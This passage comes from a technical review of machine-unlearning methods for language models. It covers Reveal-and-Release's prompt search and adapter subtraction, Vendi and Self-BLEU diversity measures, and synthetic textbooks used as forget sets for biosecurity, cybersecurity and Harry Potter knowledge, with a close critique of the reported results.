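$$FC(x) = \text{constant} + \alpha\sum_i F_i\, m_i g_i + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i F_i\, g_i^2 .$$

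The middle term is a weighted version of the inner product that predicts how one update affects another set of facts. Learning $x$ moves the weights opposite to $g$, so the term is large when learning $x$ would undo the fine-tuning. Forgetting such an answer by gradient ascent moves the weights along $g$, in the same direction as the fine-tuning. The last term favours answers with large gradients, whatever their direction.

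Training alternates seven examples of the new task with one high-scoring answer for the model to forget. Jiang and colleagues tried this on five tasks: mathematics, elementary science, sentiment, dentistry and psychology. For each task, forgetting a mixture of answers from the other four improved Llama3.2-1B, and its average accuracy rose from 39.1 to 40.9 per cent. Llama3-8B gained about two points.

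The gains depended heavily on timing. On the science questions, forgetting at regular intervals raised accuracy by 5.5 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting the same proportion of answers at random moments lowered it by 10.1 per cent, and doing all the forgetting first lowered it by 73.9 per cent. Removing conflicting knowledge therefore probably does not explain all of the improvement.

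It is also unclear how much knowledge the models lost. In about half of the pairings, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell by nearly 100 per cent. Most of those tasks were multiple choice, where guessing would score at least 12.5 per cent, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped choosing an option. Jiang and colleagues saw this on other tasks. One model fine-tuned on mathematics reasoned coherently about the sentiment of a film review but then answered "(6 - 2 - 2) = 2".

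To study outdated library functions, Liu and colleagues used unfinished programs as prompts. They searched public code for uses of the newer functions, found 65,596 examples, and cut each one off just before the call. The model then continued each program five times, with enough randomness for the continuations to differ. They kept a case if at least one continuation used the outdated function.

Sampling several times picks up habits that the single most probable answer would miss. In one example, only one of five continuations used the outdated function `torch.norm`. If a model uses an outdated function with probability $p$ in some context, at least one of five samples will contain it with probability $1-(1-p)^5$, or 41 per cent when $p$ is 0.1. Liu and colleagues also built the retain set from these samples, keeping for each context a continuation with the most frequent function that was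 not outdated.

Forgetting carried over to new contexts. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen2.5-Coder used the outdated functions in 5.4 per cent of continuations in the training contexts and 5.1 per cent in contexts held back from training, down from about 34 per cent in both. This is much better than the results for invented authors, probably because the held-back contexts involve the same functions as the training contexts. Functions that became outdated after a model's training data ended were harder to remove, but that comparison covers only three functions for one model and seven for another.

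### What a fixed prompt leaves out

A fixed list of prompts can only elicit what its writer thought to ask about. Of the 145 outdated functions that Liu and colleagues started with, at most 81 appeared in the forget data for any one model. The model may never use the others, or it may use them in other kinds of code. All the prompts came from programs that already used the newer function, so older programs, where the model might be more likely to use the outdated one, were unlikely to be included.

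A prompt that gives only a name has a similar bias, because its wording favours some kinds of fact. A short biography will usually cover birth, family and career, but RWKU also includes a question about how many novellas are in King's *Different Seasons*. In a test on TOFU, *From Anchors to Supervision* found that DirectQA recovered birthplaces and parents' occupations but missed birth years, awards and book titles. The genres it produced were all wrong. DirectQA's prompt asks for an author's main information, so it is least likely to bring out minor details, which may be what a private person wants removed.

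## Reveal-and-Release: searching for prompts that draw out varied knowledge

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed prompt with an algorithm that tries many instructions to find ones whose answers are relevant to the target and unlike those already in the forget set. They applied this method, Reveal-and-Release, to one behaviour, producing toxic text, and two skills, picking out people's names in a passage and writing code. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

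### Searching for an instruction

A written instruction is hard to improve in small steps because changing one word can greatly change its effect. In *Use Your INSTINCT*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem with soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors used in place of word embeddings at the start of a model's input. Because soft prompts consist of numbers, an algorithm can search over them numerically. Lin and colleagues place the soft prompt before a few worked examples of a task and the words "The instruction was to", and an open-weight model completes the sentence, producing an ordinary written instruction. The winning instructions in *Reveal and Release* all begin with those words, so Xie and colleagues presumably convert their soft prompts in the same way.

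Testing an instruction takes a lot of compute, because a model has to answer many inputs with it before anyone can score the answers. The search algorithm, NeuralUCB, therefore trains a small neural network to predict the score of a soft prompt $z$ from the results so far. It next tests the soft prompt with the highest value of

$$m(z) + \nu\,\sigma(z),$$

where $m(z)$ is the predicted score, $\sigma(z)$ measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $\nu$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. A soft prompt can come out on top because the network predicts a high score or because the search has tried nothing like it. Lin and colleagues tested 165 soft prompts for each task, the first 40 of them chosen at random.

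Their score was accuracy on questions with known answers. Xie and colleagues replace it with a score for relevance and variety, and run the search several times over:

1. Start the network with ten high-scoring soft prompts from earlier rounds.
2. Let NeuralUCB choose a soft prompt, and have the target model answer a set of inputs under the resulting instruction. Score the answers for relevance, and for variety when pooled with the forget set so far. Update the network with the score and repeat.
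3. Generate answers with the best instruction found, add them to the forget set, and go back to step 1.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and one pass through all three steps is one round of the outer loop. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds each for toxicity and coding, so each of those forget sets comes from just three instructions.

The inputs come from existing datasets. For toxicity, Xie and colleagues took the openings of texts from RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments, discarded the original continuations, and had the model write its own. For coding, they used the problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with 374 reference solutions. The three rounds produced 1,009 distinct programs, slightly fewer than the 1,122 that three passes through 374 problems would give. The search therefore varies only the instruction around each problem, and the selection of problems in MBPP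 determines which parts of programming come up.

### Measuring variety with the Vendi score

In the search, Xie and colleagues measure how varied a set of texts is with the Vendi score, adapted from a measure of biodiversity (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*). The score can be read as the effective number of different items in the set.

To compute it for $n$ texts, first fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Divide every entry by $n$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of the resulting matrix. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they have an entropy like that of a probability distribution. The Vendi score is the exponential of that entropy:

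$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

with $0\log 0$ counted as 0.

Suppose a model gives four answers, of which the first two are identical, the last two are identical, and the pairs have nothing in common. Then

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is $\log 2$, so the Vendi score is 2. The table gives the same calculation for other sets of four.

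| Four answers | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three alike, one unrelated | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two distinct pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | ⅝, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

For real text, the similarities come from an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.

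The Vendi score is a reasonable choice for this task, but not the best one. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences whose variety they controlled. They scored how well each measure ranked the sets by variety, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and Graph Entropy averaged 0.88. They recommend the Vendi score as the second choice for general use, and found that results for individual measures could change with the embedding model. They tested only sentences, so it is unclear how well the ranking holds for Python programs.

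A high Vendi score also doesn't imply high coverage, because the score depends only on the texts in the set, not on what the model knows but left out. The score also ignores quality, so nonsense scores as high as knowledge if it is equally varied. Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality, and here the relevance score is that measure.

### Combining variety with relevance

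With $v$ for the Vendi score and $\tau$ for relevance, the search maximises a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}.$$

People use harmonic means so that a low value on either measure pulls down the total, which works if the two measures share a scale. Here, relevance runs from 0 to 1 (for example, a toxicity rating or the share of programs that pass their tests), but the Vendi score starts at 1 and can reach the hundreds in a large set. The published algorithm uses the raw Vendi score, and the paper gives no value for $\alpha$.

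For example, with equal weights, a relevance of 0.9 and a forget set with a Vendi score of 100, the combined score is 1.784. If a new instruction produced a batch as large as the existing set, the Vendi score would stay at 100 if the batch only repeated the old material, and double to 200 if it were just as varied and entirely unrelated. That doubling would raise the combined score to only 1.792, an increase of less than half a per cent. Raising relevance from 0.90 to 0.91 instead would increase the combined score more, to 1.804.

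In general, a small percentage change in variety counts $\alpha\tau/\big((1-\alpha)v\big)$ times as much as the same percentage change in relevance. In this example the ratio is 0.009, and $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.99 for the two to count equally. Unless Xie and colleagues set it that high, or rescaled the Vendi score without saying so, they were mostly searching for relevance. Multiplying the two measures would avoid the problem, because doubling the Vendi score would then double the total, whatever the score's size. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) had already extended the Vendi score to account for each item's quality.

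The selected instructions are what one would expect from a search for relevance. For toxicity, the best instruction in the first round was to "generate a response that is toxic and insulting". The second round changed "generate" to "provide", and the third asked for an AI system that can generate such a response. The coding instructions vary more, but not usefully. One specifies a function that takes an integer and returns a string, regardless of what the MBPP problem requires. The other two end with a specific exercise, such as finding the longest distance to a point on a grid.

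The repetition may also arise because different soft prompts often lead to the same instruction, as Lin and colleagues found, and because there may not be many good ways to request an insult. The answers can still vary, because the 89,497 in the toxicity set respond to many different openings. But an engineer could have written "generate a response that is toxic and insulting" without any search. Xie and colleagues concede that their instructions are "not always ideal", and they don't compare them with a handwritten one, so the paper doesn't show that the search draws out knowledge a fixed prompt would miss.

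The search also needs something outside the model to score relevance. Xie and colleagues call this a mild assumption, since anyone who wants to evaluate unlearning needs such a measure. That seems right for toxicity, which has ready-made classifiers. For coding, they measured relevance by the share of programs that passed their tests, so someone already had to know what correct programs would output. Scoring relevance would be harder still if the target were facts about a private individual. Any sentence containing her name would score well on a simple measure, and a scorer that could distinguish true details from invented ones would need the true details. None of the three tasks involves facts about a person, so the method remains untested on the kind of request that motivates much of this research.

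### Subtracting what the model has learned

For the release step, Xie and colleagues build on *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method trains a LoRA adapter that makes the model better at the target, then subtracts it. The adapter changes a layer's output from $h$ to $h + BAx$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two matrices. Subtracting the adapter means flipping the sign of $B$ only, because flipping both signs would leave $BAx$ unchanged.

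For a single tiny training step, subtracting the adapter is the same as gradient ascent, but the two methods differ over a full training run. The adapter trains on an ordinary loss, which cannot fall below zero, so training doesn't run away as it does when gradient ascent ruins a model. The danger comes afterwards, when the engineer chooses how much to scale the adapter before subtracting it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept this weight between 0 and 1. They trained an adapter on toxic comments and subtracted it from GPT-2 Large with a weight of 1. The share of toxic outputs fell from 5.8 to 0.1 per cent. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better), rose only from 16.44 to 16.67 on Wikipedia text. On Alpaca-LoRA, a chat model based on LLaMA, they used a weight of 0.4, which halved the average toxicity of its answers to toxic instructions.

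Reveal-and-Release repeats the subtraction and puts a repair step in between. After subtracting a first forget adapter, Xie and colleagues train a retain adapter on data the model should still handle well, starting from the damaged model, and add it. They then train a new forget adapter on the repaired model and subtract that. After $t$ rounds the weights are

$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\,\Delta_{\text{forget}}^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(\lambda_i\,\Delta_{\text{retain}}^{(i)} - \mu_i\,\Delta_{\text{forget}}^{(i)}\Big),$$

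where $\Phi_0$ is the original model, each $\Delta$ is an adapter, and the $\mu$s and $\lambda$s are the chosen weights. Toxicity and coding took one round, and names took three.

Only the release step repeats, although the paper's full title includes the word "iterative". The search produces one finished forget set, and every forget adapter trains on it. The method doesn't check what the partly unlearned model can still produce, so anything missing from the original set is never added.

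The first subtraction uses very large weights (3 for toxicity, 5 for names and 4 for coding), which other work suggests is risky. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a large weight can damage general abilities. In experiments on image models, *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) found that a weight of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. A weight of 1 lowered it by 35.2 points on the target and by 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Above 1, accuracy fell in parallel on all three tasks, so the subtraction no longer singled out the target.

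Weights from different experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because three times a small change may be less than one times a large one. A model probably has little to learn from text it has just written, so the first adapter may have been a small change that needed a large weight. That would also explain why weights of 0.1 to 0.4 were enough later on. By then the same text had become less probable under the model, so an adapter had more to learn from it. This is only a guess, because Xie and colleagues don't report the size of their adapters.

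A single weight for the whole adapter also can't adjust individual parameters separately. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each parameter its own multiplier, which is larger for parameters that matter for the forget set and smaller for those that matter for the retain set. *SoK* (2025) describes a variant that trains several models with different settings and subtracts only the changes whose sign is the same in all of them.

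### The toxicity run, step by step

Xie and colleagues measured toxicity by having the model continue each test prompt 25 times and rating every continuation from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, an automatic classifier. The toxicity score is each prompt's highest rating, averaged over the prompts. The table shows this score for the challenging prompts, which are the most likely to produce toxic text.

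| Step | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| Subtract forget adapter, weight 3 | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Add retain adapter, weight 0.3 | 0.469 | 6.87 |
| Subtract new forget adapter, weight 0.2 | 0.305 | 7.55 |

The first subtraction produced most of the reduction in toxicity. Adding the retain adapter lowered perplexity below its original value but restored about a third of the toxicity that the model had lost. The last subtraction removed that and slightly more. Compared with stopping after the first step, the extra round lowered toxicity by 0.037 and perplexity by 0.26, a modest improvement.

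Xie and colleagues' rule for choosing the weights is that each subtraction should either remove at least 90 per cent of the target behaviour or reduce the target by more than it reduces utility. The toxicity run doesn't clearly follow this rule. The first subtraction cut the toxicity score by 53 per cent. The score fell by 0.39 while perplexity rose by 0.60, but it isn't obvious how to compare those two numbers. They acknowledge that choosing weights still takes trial and error. The exact values may not matter much, because in a test on coding, removing only 60 per cent at each step led to a similar result after more steps.

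The rebound was larger for names. The target here was the ability to identify people in a passage, and the retain data covered organisations, concepts, locations and dates. Performance is measured by F1 score, which combines the share of real names found with the share of answers that are correct. After the third subtraction, F1 for people had fallen to 0.031. Adding a retain adapter trained only on the other four types raised it to 0.321. A final subtraction with a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 0.143, which Xie and colleagues report as their result.

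The subtraction had probably disrupted mainly the general skill of listing entities. A model that had lost the ability to recognise people should not regain it from practice on dates and organisations, and the average F1 on the other four types had also fallen, from 0.464 to 0.203. Coding showed a similar but smaller recovery when an adapter trained on mathematics problems doubled the pass rate from 0.053 to 0.106.

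Xie and colleagues argue that the forget and retain adapters hardly interfere with each other because they change the model in nearly unrelated directions. They took the eight main directions of each adapter and computed an overlap, which averaged below 0.05 on all three tasks. They say this measure runs from 0 to 1, but with eight directions its maximum is $1/\sqrt8$, or about 0.35, even for identical adapters. An overlap of 0.05 is still low, but another of their experiments shows that low overlap doesn't prevent the rebound. Starting from a model with an F1 of 0.052 for people, they added a retain adapter trained to be orthogonal to the forget adapter, and F1 rose to 0.237, compared with 0.213 for an ordinary retain adapter.

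### Results on the three tasks

Xie and colleagues compared the finished method with several others. RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from which NPO derives, trains the model on pairs of answers. Ext-Sub tries to remove general ability from an adapter before subtracting it. The external adapter method subtracts an adapter trained on existing data, and does so only once. For names, the table gives the mean F1 over the four retained types. MBPP measures coding and GSM8K measures school mathematics, both as the share of problems solved.

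| Method | Toxicity ↓ | Perplexity ↓ | People F1 ↓ | Other types F1 ↑ | MBPP ↓ | GSM8K ↑ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.693 | 0.744 |
| DPO | 0.687 | 8.96 | 0.414 | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.745 |
| RMU | 0.701 | 7.21 | 0.345 | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.746 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.445 | 7.86 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.066 | 0.553 |
| External adapter | 0.448 | 10.41 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.019 | 0.652 |
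| Reveal-and-Release | 0.305 | 7.55 | 0.143 | 0.493 | 0.003 | 0.651 |

Reveal-and-Release produced the most forgetting on all three tasks. Its lead in the toxicity scores is clear, but the test was small. The toxicity rates are all multiples of 1/104 for challenging prompts and 1/896 for the rest, which implies a test of 1,000 prompts. The model produced toxic text for 5 of the 104 challenging prompts after Reveal-and-Release and for 8 after Ext-Sub.

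Some of the paper's claims about utility are wrong. Xie and colleagues write that their method has substantially lower perplexity than all the baselines, but RMU's is lower and almost the same as the original model's. This error hardly matters, because RMU barely reduced toxicity. A second error, in the coding experiment, is more important. They describe their mathematics score as comparable to that of the best baseline, but RMU scored 0.746 to their 0.651, a gap of about seven times the standard error of either score. RMU cut the coding pass rate by 70 per cent with no loss in mathematics, while their method removed nearly all coding ability and lost nine points in mathematics. Someone who wanted to weaken a model's coding without harming anything else might well prefer RMU.

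Some loss in mathematics was to be expected. According to *SoK*, theory supports subtracting a task when it is unrelated to the retained tasks or contradicts them. Coding is related to mathematics and does not contradict it. Xie and colleagues chose mathematics as the retain task because earlier work had found that the two activate overlapping neurons.

For names, Reveal-and-Release has the best score on the retained types, higher even than the original model's. This reflects extra training rather than unusually precise forgetting, since its retain adapters were trained on exactly those four types. The external adapter had no such repair step, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from self-generated data and how much from repair.

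### The model's own data against existing data

Xie and colleagues tested each kind of data separately. They trained one adapter on each kind, subtracted it once, and chose the weights so that the models forgot roughly the same amount.

| Task and forget data | Target score ↓ | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity: existing RealToxicityPrompts text | 0.325 | perplexity 10.40 |
| Toxicity: model's own text, Civil Comments inputs | 0.338 | perplexity 9.62 |
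| Toxicity: model's own text, RealToxicityPrompts inputs | 0.342 | perplexity 7.81 |
| People: existing labels | 0.248 | F1 on other types 0.228 |
| People: model's own labels | 0.247 | F1 on other types 0.280 |

On both tasks, the model's own data did less harm at a similar level of forgetting. Xie and colleagues think this is because that data is closer to what the model learned in training. The extra damage from never-learned facts in Kim and colleagues' experiment would fit that explanation.

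The toxicity gap is hard to interpret, however. The external adapter has almost the same perplexity here as in the main results, but its toxicity score is 0.325 instead of 0.448, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The choice of inputs also had a large effect. Replacing Civil Comments inputs with RealToxicityPrompts ones lowered perplexity by 1.81, although the model wrote the text in both cases. The perplexity gap between the existing text and the Civil Comments set was only 0.78.

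The measure may also favour self-generated data. Xie and colleagues computed perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which people wrote. Subtracting an adapter trained on human writing could make all human writing less probable, including Wikipedia. An adapter trained on the model's own prose would have less of this effect. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference in style and is weak evidence of how well the data matches the model's knowledge.

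There is no matched comparison for coding, and the main results show almost no difference. The external adapter reached a pass rate of 0.019 with a mathematics score of 0.652, even though it had no repair step, against 0.003 and 0.651 for Reveal-and-Release. On a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the external adapter did far worse on two tasks. It raised perplexity from 5 to 132 in the toxicity test and cut F1 to zero on all five types in the names test. Failure this broad probably means that too much was subtracted from the model, so these results reflect the subtraction weight more than the data.

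That leaves names as the cleanest comparison, since both adapters learned the same task and produced almost identical forgetting. The adapter trained on the model's own labels preserved more performance on the other entity types. But this was also the only task without a prompt search, because Xie and colleagues considered the diversity score inapplicable to it. They instead had the model label each passage with a single fixed prompt.

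## Synthetic textbooks written by a language model

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a textbook written by a language model as the forget set. An engineer supplies the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity", and the language model plans and writes a textbook about it. Unlike Reveal-and-Release, this method doesn't need a dataset of inputs or something outside the model to score its answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues aim to replace forget sets built by experts, which they say can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

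In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini writes the textbook used for unlearning in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the data is generated but not self-generated. Mistral and Llama 3 write their own textbooks only in a smaller follow-up.

### From a name to 20,000 passages

The writing takes four steps:

1. Ask for ten subdomains of the domain.
2. For each subdomain, ask for 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. That makes 800 points.
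3. Ask for five chapters on each point, which makes 4,000 chapters.
4. Split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

The published samples each run to several sentences, so the pieces are probably short paragraphs.

The chapter prompt names the subdomain, the audience and the bullet point, so the model answers each exact prompt only five times. When Ma and colleagues kept repeating one prompt, they got few new questions. An outline is a simple way to avoid this problem, but it also limits what the book can contain, because no later step checks for topics the writer left out of its 800 points.

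Some of the generated text has little to do with anything dangerous. One biosecurity passage recommends "participatory governance models", and another explains that tea is important to daily life in many Asian cultures. The method is also better suited to removing knowledge of a field with a syllabus than knowledge of a person. Zhu and colleagues did not test it on a person, and if a model wrote 800 bullet points about a private individual, most of them would be made up.

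### Combining forgetting and damage in one score

Zhu and colleagues tested unlearning on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels. They used the WMDP questions for the first two and four-choice questions about the story for the novels. Their unlearning methods were RMU and two that train LoRA adapters, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). RR turns the model's activations on forget text away from their original direction. ELM makes the model's output on the target resemble that of someone who knows little about it.

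They combine forgetting and damage in a score they call unlearning utility:

$$U = -\tfrac12 S_f + \tfrac12 S_r .$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the target questions, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA. For example, unlearning the GPT-4o-mini textbook with RMU cut Llama 3's accuracy on Harry Potter from 75.6 to 26.2 per cent, a fall of 65.3 per cent. Its general scores fell by 2.4 per cent on average. The score is therefore $32.7 - 1.2 = 31.5$.

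Guessing on a four-choice test gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the practical maximum score depends on the model's starting accuracy. A model that falls to chance without losing general ability scores about 32 on biosecurity and 33 on Harry Potter. On cybersecurity, where both models started with lower accuracy, the same fall gives only 19.9 for Mistral and 23.3 for Llama 3. A score of 19 is therefore close to the maximum for Mistral on cybersecurity but mediocre on biosecurity.

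The method needs only a domain name to write the textbook, but choosing the unlearning settings also took questions about the domain. For RMU alone, Zhu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings and random seeds for each forget set, and reported the average of the three with the best scores. They chose those three using the same target questions they used for the results. Someone who wanted to remove a new domain would have to find or write such questions first.

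### The textbook against expert data

The Harry Potter experiments compare the textbook with excerpts from the novels. With RMU on Llama 3, the excerpts scored 8.7 against the textbook's 31.5, largely because unlearning with the excerpts lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 75.3 to 20.6 per cent. The textbook also scored higher with ELM on Mistral (22.9 against 7.8) and with RR on Llama 3 (33.4 against 29.4).

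The published table has errors in the other three comparisons. For RMU on Mistral, it lists scores of 31.64 for the textbook and 13.63 for the novels, one of the paper's largest gaps. But the accuracies printed beside the novels' score imply a general loss of about 3 per cent, not the stated 37.9 per cent, and a score of about 30. Either the accuracies or the score must be wrong, and if the score is wrong, the gap almost disappears. For RR on Mistral and ELM on Llama 3, the table repeats the same accuracies for both forget sets but lists different scores. The ELM accuracies fit the novels' score of 5.01 and not the textbook's 16.28, so the textbook's own accuracies are probably missing.

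Xu and colleagues later got the opposite result when they compared the two forget sets using different unlearning methods on a model trained on the books for MUSE. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO left the model almost useless with either set. With a term added to limit the damage, the novels did better than the textbook on every measure. The model recited less, answered fewer questions about the books and kept more of its other knowledge. For NPO, the score for retained knowledge was 14.5 with the novels and 9.3 with the textbook. The textbook's advantage may therefore depend on the unlearning method. Zhu and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice knowledge, not whether the model could still recite the text.

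For the two hazardous domains, the comparison is with the forget sets that came with WMDP.

| Model and method | Biosecurity, textbook | Biosecurity, experts | Cybersecurity, textbook | Cybersecurity, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, RMU | 22.4 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| Mistral, RR | 21.5 | 29.4 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, ELM | 13.5 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 15.5 | 28.4 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
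| Llama 3, RR | 21.4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 12.6 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 13.5 |

Zhu and colleagues call the textbook comparable to expert data. That seems fair for cybersecurity, where most of the gaps are small and the expert set failed badly once. It is generous for biosecurity, where the experts' papers did better in five of six cases. The gap was largest for RMU on Llama 3, where the textbook scored 15.54 and the experts' papers scored 28.35. In that case, training on the textbook did not measurably harm general ability, but the model still answered 49.2 per cent of the dangerous questions correctly, against 27.8 per cent after training on the experts' papers.

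The textbook's one win on biosecurity may not hold for other models. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 with the same range of settings, ELM left accuracy at 60.2 per cent with the textbook and 32.2 per cent with the expert set.

Zhu and colleagues used two large language models as judges, and both rated the textbook more relevant to biosecurity than the expert set. Relevance to the name of a domain is evidently a poor guide to what works as forget data. A passage on biosecurity policy is relevant to biosecurity, but the WMDP questions are about pathogens and laboratory methods.

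The textbook has a clearer advantage over cheaper automatic methods, such as a list of key facts from GPT-4o-mini or a set of documents filtered by topic. Each of these beat the textbook in a few cases but failed completely in others. With RMU on Llama 3, for instance, the fact list left biosecurity accuracy unchanged. The textbook's lowest score in any of the main tests was 9.8.

### Whether more varied text helps

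The reason for planning subdomains, audiences and bullet points is to make the text more varied. To check that it does, Zhu and colleagues use Self-BLEU, a measure that Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced to catch text generators that keep producing the same few sentences. BLEU scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in some reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each text $s_i$ in a set of $n$, uses all the others as references, and averages the results:

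$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\big(s_i,\ \{s_j : j\neq i\}\big).$$

A higher Self-BLEU value means less variety in wording. "Harry caught the golden snitch" and "Harry caught the golden egg" share three of their four word pairs, so including both would raise the value. "The Seeker seized a small winged ball" shares no word pairs with the first sentence, although it describes the same event. A set of paraphrases can therefore look varied by this measure without containing more knowledge.

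The next table shows how scores changed as Zhu and colleagues removed the planning steps one at a time. The scores are averages over both models and all three unlearning methods.

| Textbook | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Biosecurity: score | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All steps | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
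| No bullet points or audiences | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Domain name only | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Planning made the wording more varied. The full textbook also scored highest on biosecurity, and on Harry Potter it averaged 28.1, compared with 21.7 for the version written from the name alone. The added variety brought no clear gain on cybersecurity.

The averages make the biosecurity result look stronger than it is, because much of it comes from one combination, RR on Llama 3, where the full textbook scored 21.4 and the three simpler ones scored between 4.0 and 5.3. Without that combination, the full textbook's lead over the simplest one shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.1. With RMU, the least varied textbook did best on both models.

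One likely reason is that RMU uses so little of the text. A run has at most 100 steps of four passages each, so it uses no more than 400 of the 20,000 passages. RR uses up to 1,600 and ELM up to 6,400. With ELM, the full textbook did better than every simpler version on both models, which fits the idea that variety matters more when training uses more of the set. But nobody has tested this directly by varying the number of passages.

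On cybersecurity there was often little room for improvement. With RR, every version of the textbook came within three points of the ceiling on both models. Pal and colleagues' findings also suggest that the choice of passages matters little on WMDP. They tried selecting forget data by gradient size, by position within a cluster of similar texts and by how well the model had memorized it, but none of these was reliably better than picking at random. This held for biosecurity as well as cybersecurity, however, so it doesn't explain why the two domains differed here.

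Variety of wording may also be the wrong thing to measure. Xu and colleagues compared five forget sets by how far apart their texts were in meaning, and the cybersecurity textbook was the least varied, below even the plain list of facts. They did not measure the simplified textbooks, so it is unclear whether the planning steps add variety of meaning.

### When the target model writes its own textbook

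In the follow-up, Zhu and colleagues ran the same four steps with Mistral and with Llama 3 as the writer. Each model then unlearned its own textbook, the other model's and GPT-4o-mini's. This design can test separately whether a model writes good forget data in general and whether its text works especially well on itself. A comparison with GPT-4o-mini alone would mix up the two. They used only RR, on biosecurity and Harry Potter.

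The choice of writer made little difference for Harry Potter. All three textbooks scored between 32.3 and 32.6 on Mistral and between 33.4 and 34.1 on Llama 3, about as high as the score can go. This shows that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can write an adequate forget set for a famous series of novels. The results for biosecurity varied more. The figures in brackets are accuracy on the WMDP questions after unlearning.

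| Writer | Score when Mistral forgets | Score when Llama 3 forgets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 (31.8%) | 21.4 (37.7%) |
| Mistral | 29.0 (27.2%) | 18.1 (44.7%) |
| Llama 3 | 12.7 (49.4%) | 12.7 (53.1%) |
| Experts (WMDP) | 29.4 (28.0%) | 26.3 (29.2%) |

Mistral's own textbook worked much better for Mistral than GPT-4o-mini's and almost as well as the expert set. It removed more of the target knowledge than GPT-4o-mini's and reduced general ability by 1.7 per cent instead of 9.9. Llama 3's own textbook was the worst of the three for Llama 3. It did not reduce general ability, but Llama 3 still answered more than half of the dangerous questions correctly.

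Mistral's results suggest that a model's text works especially well on that model. Its textbook scored 11 points higher on Mistral than on Llama 3, while GPT-4o-mini's scored the same on both, so the gap is not just because Llama 3 is harder to change. Xu and colleagues would predict this advantage, since they argue on theoretical grounds that the target model's text lies closest to what it learned. But Llama 3's textbook scored 12.7 on both models. Each model also lost less than 2 per cent of its general ability after unlearning the other's textbook, so the low damage was not specific to self-written text.

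The evidence for a special fit is suggestive at best. It consists of six averages from one unlearning method. Changing only the outline that GPT-4o-mini followed moved Mistral's score with RR from 21.5 to 14.3, a difference about as large as Mistral's gain from writing its own book.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found further support in a different setting. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, they made models forget everything outside one chosen field, such as medicine, by pushing the models' predictions towards uniform randomness. Text sampled from the model being unlearned produced stronger forgetting than passages from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They think the model's own text better reflects what it knows. They did not test text written by another model, so it is unclear whether the model's own text would work better than that.

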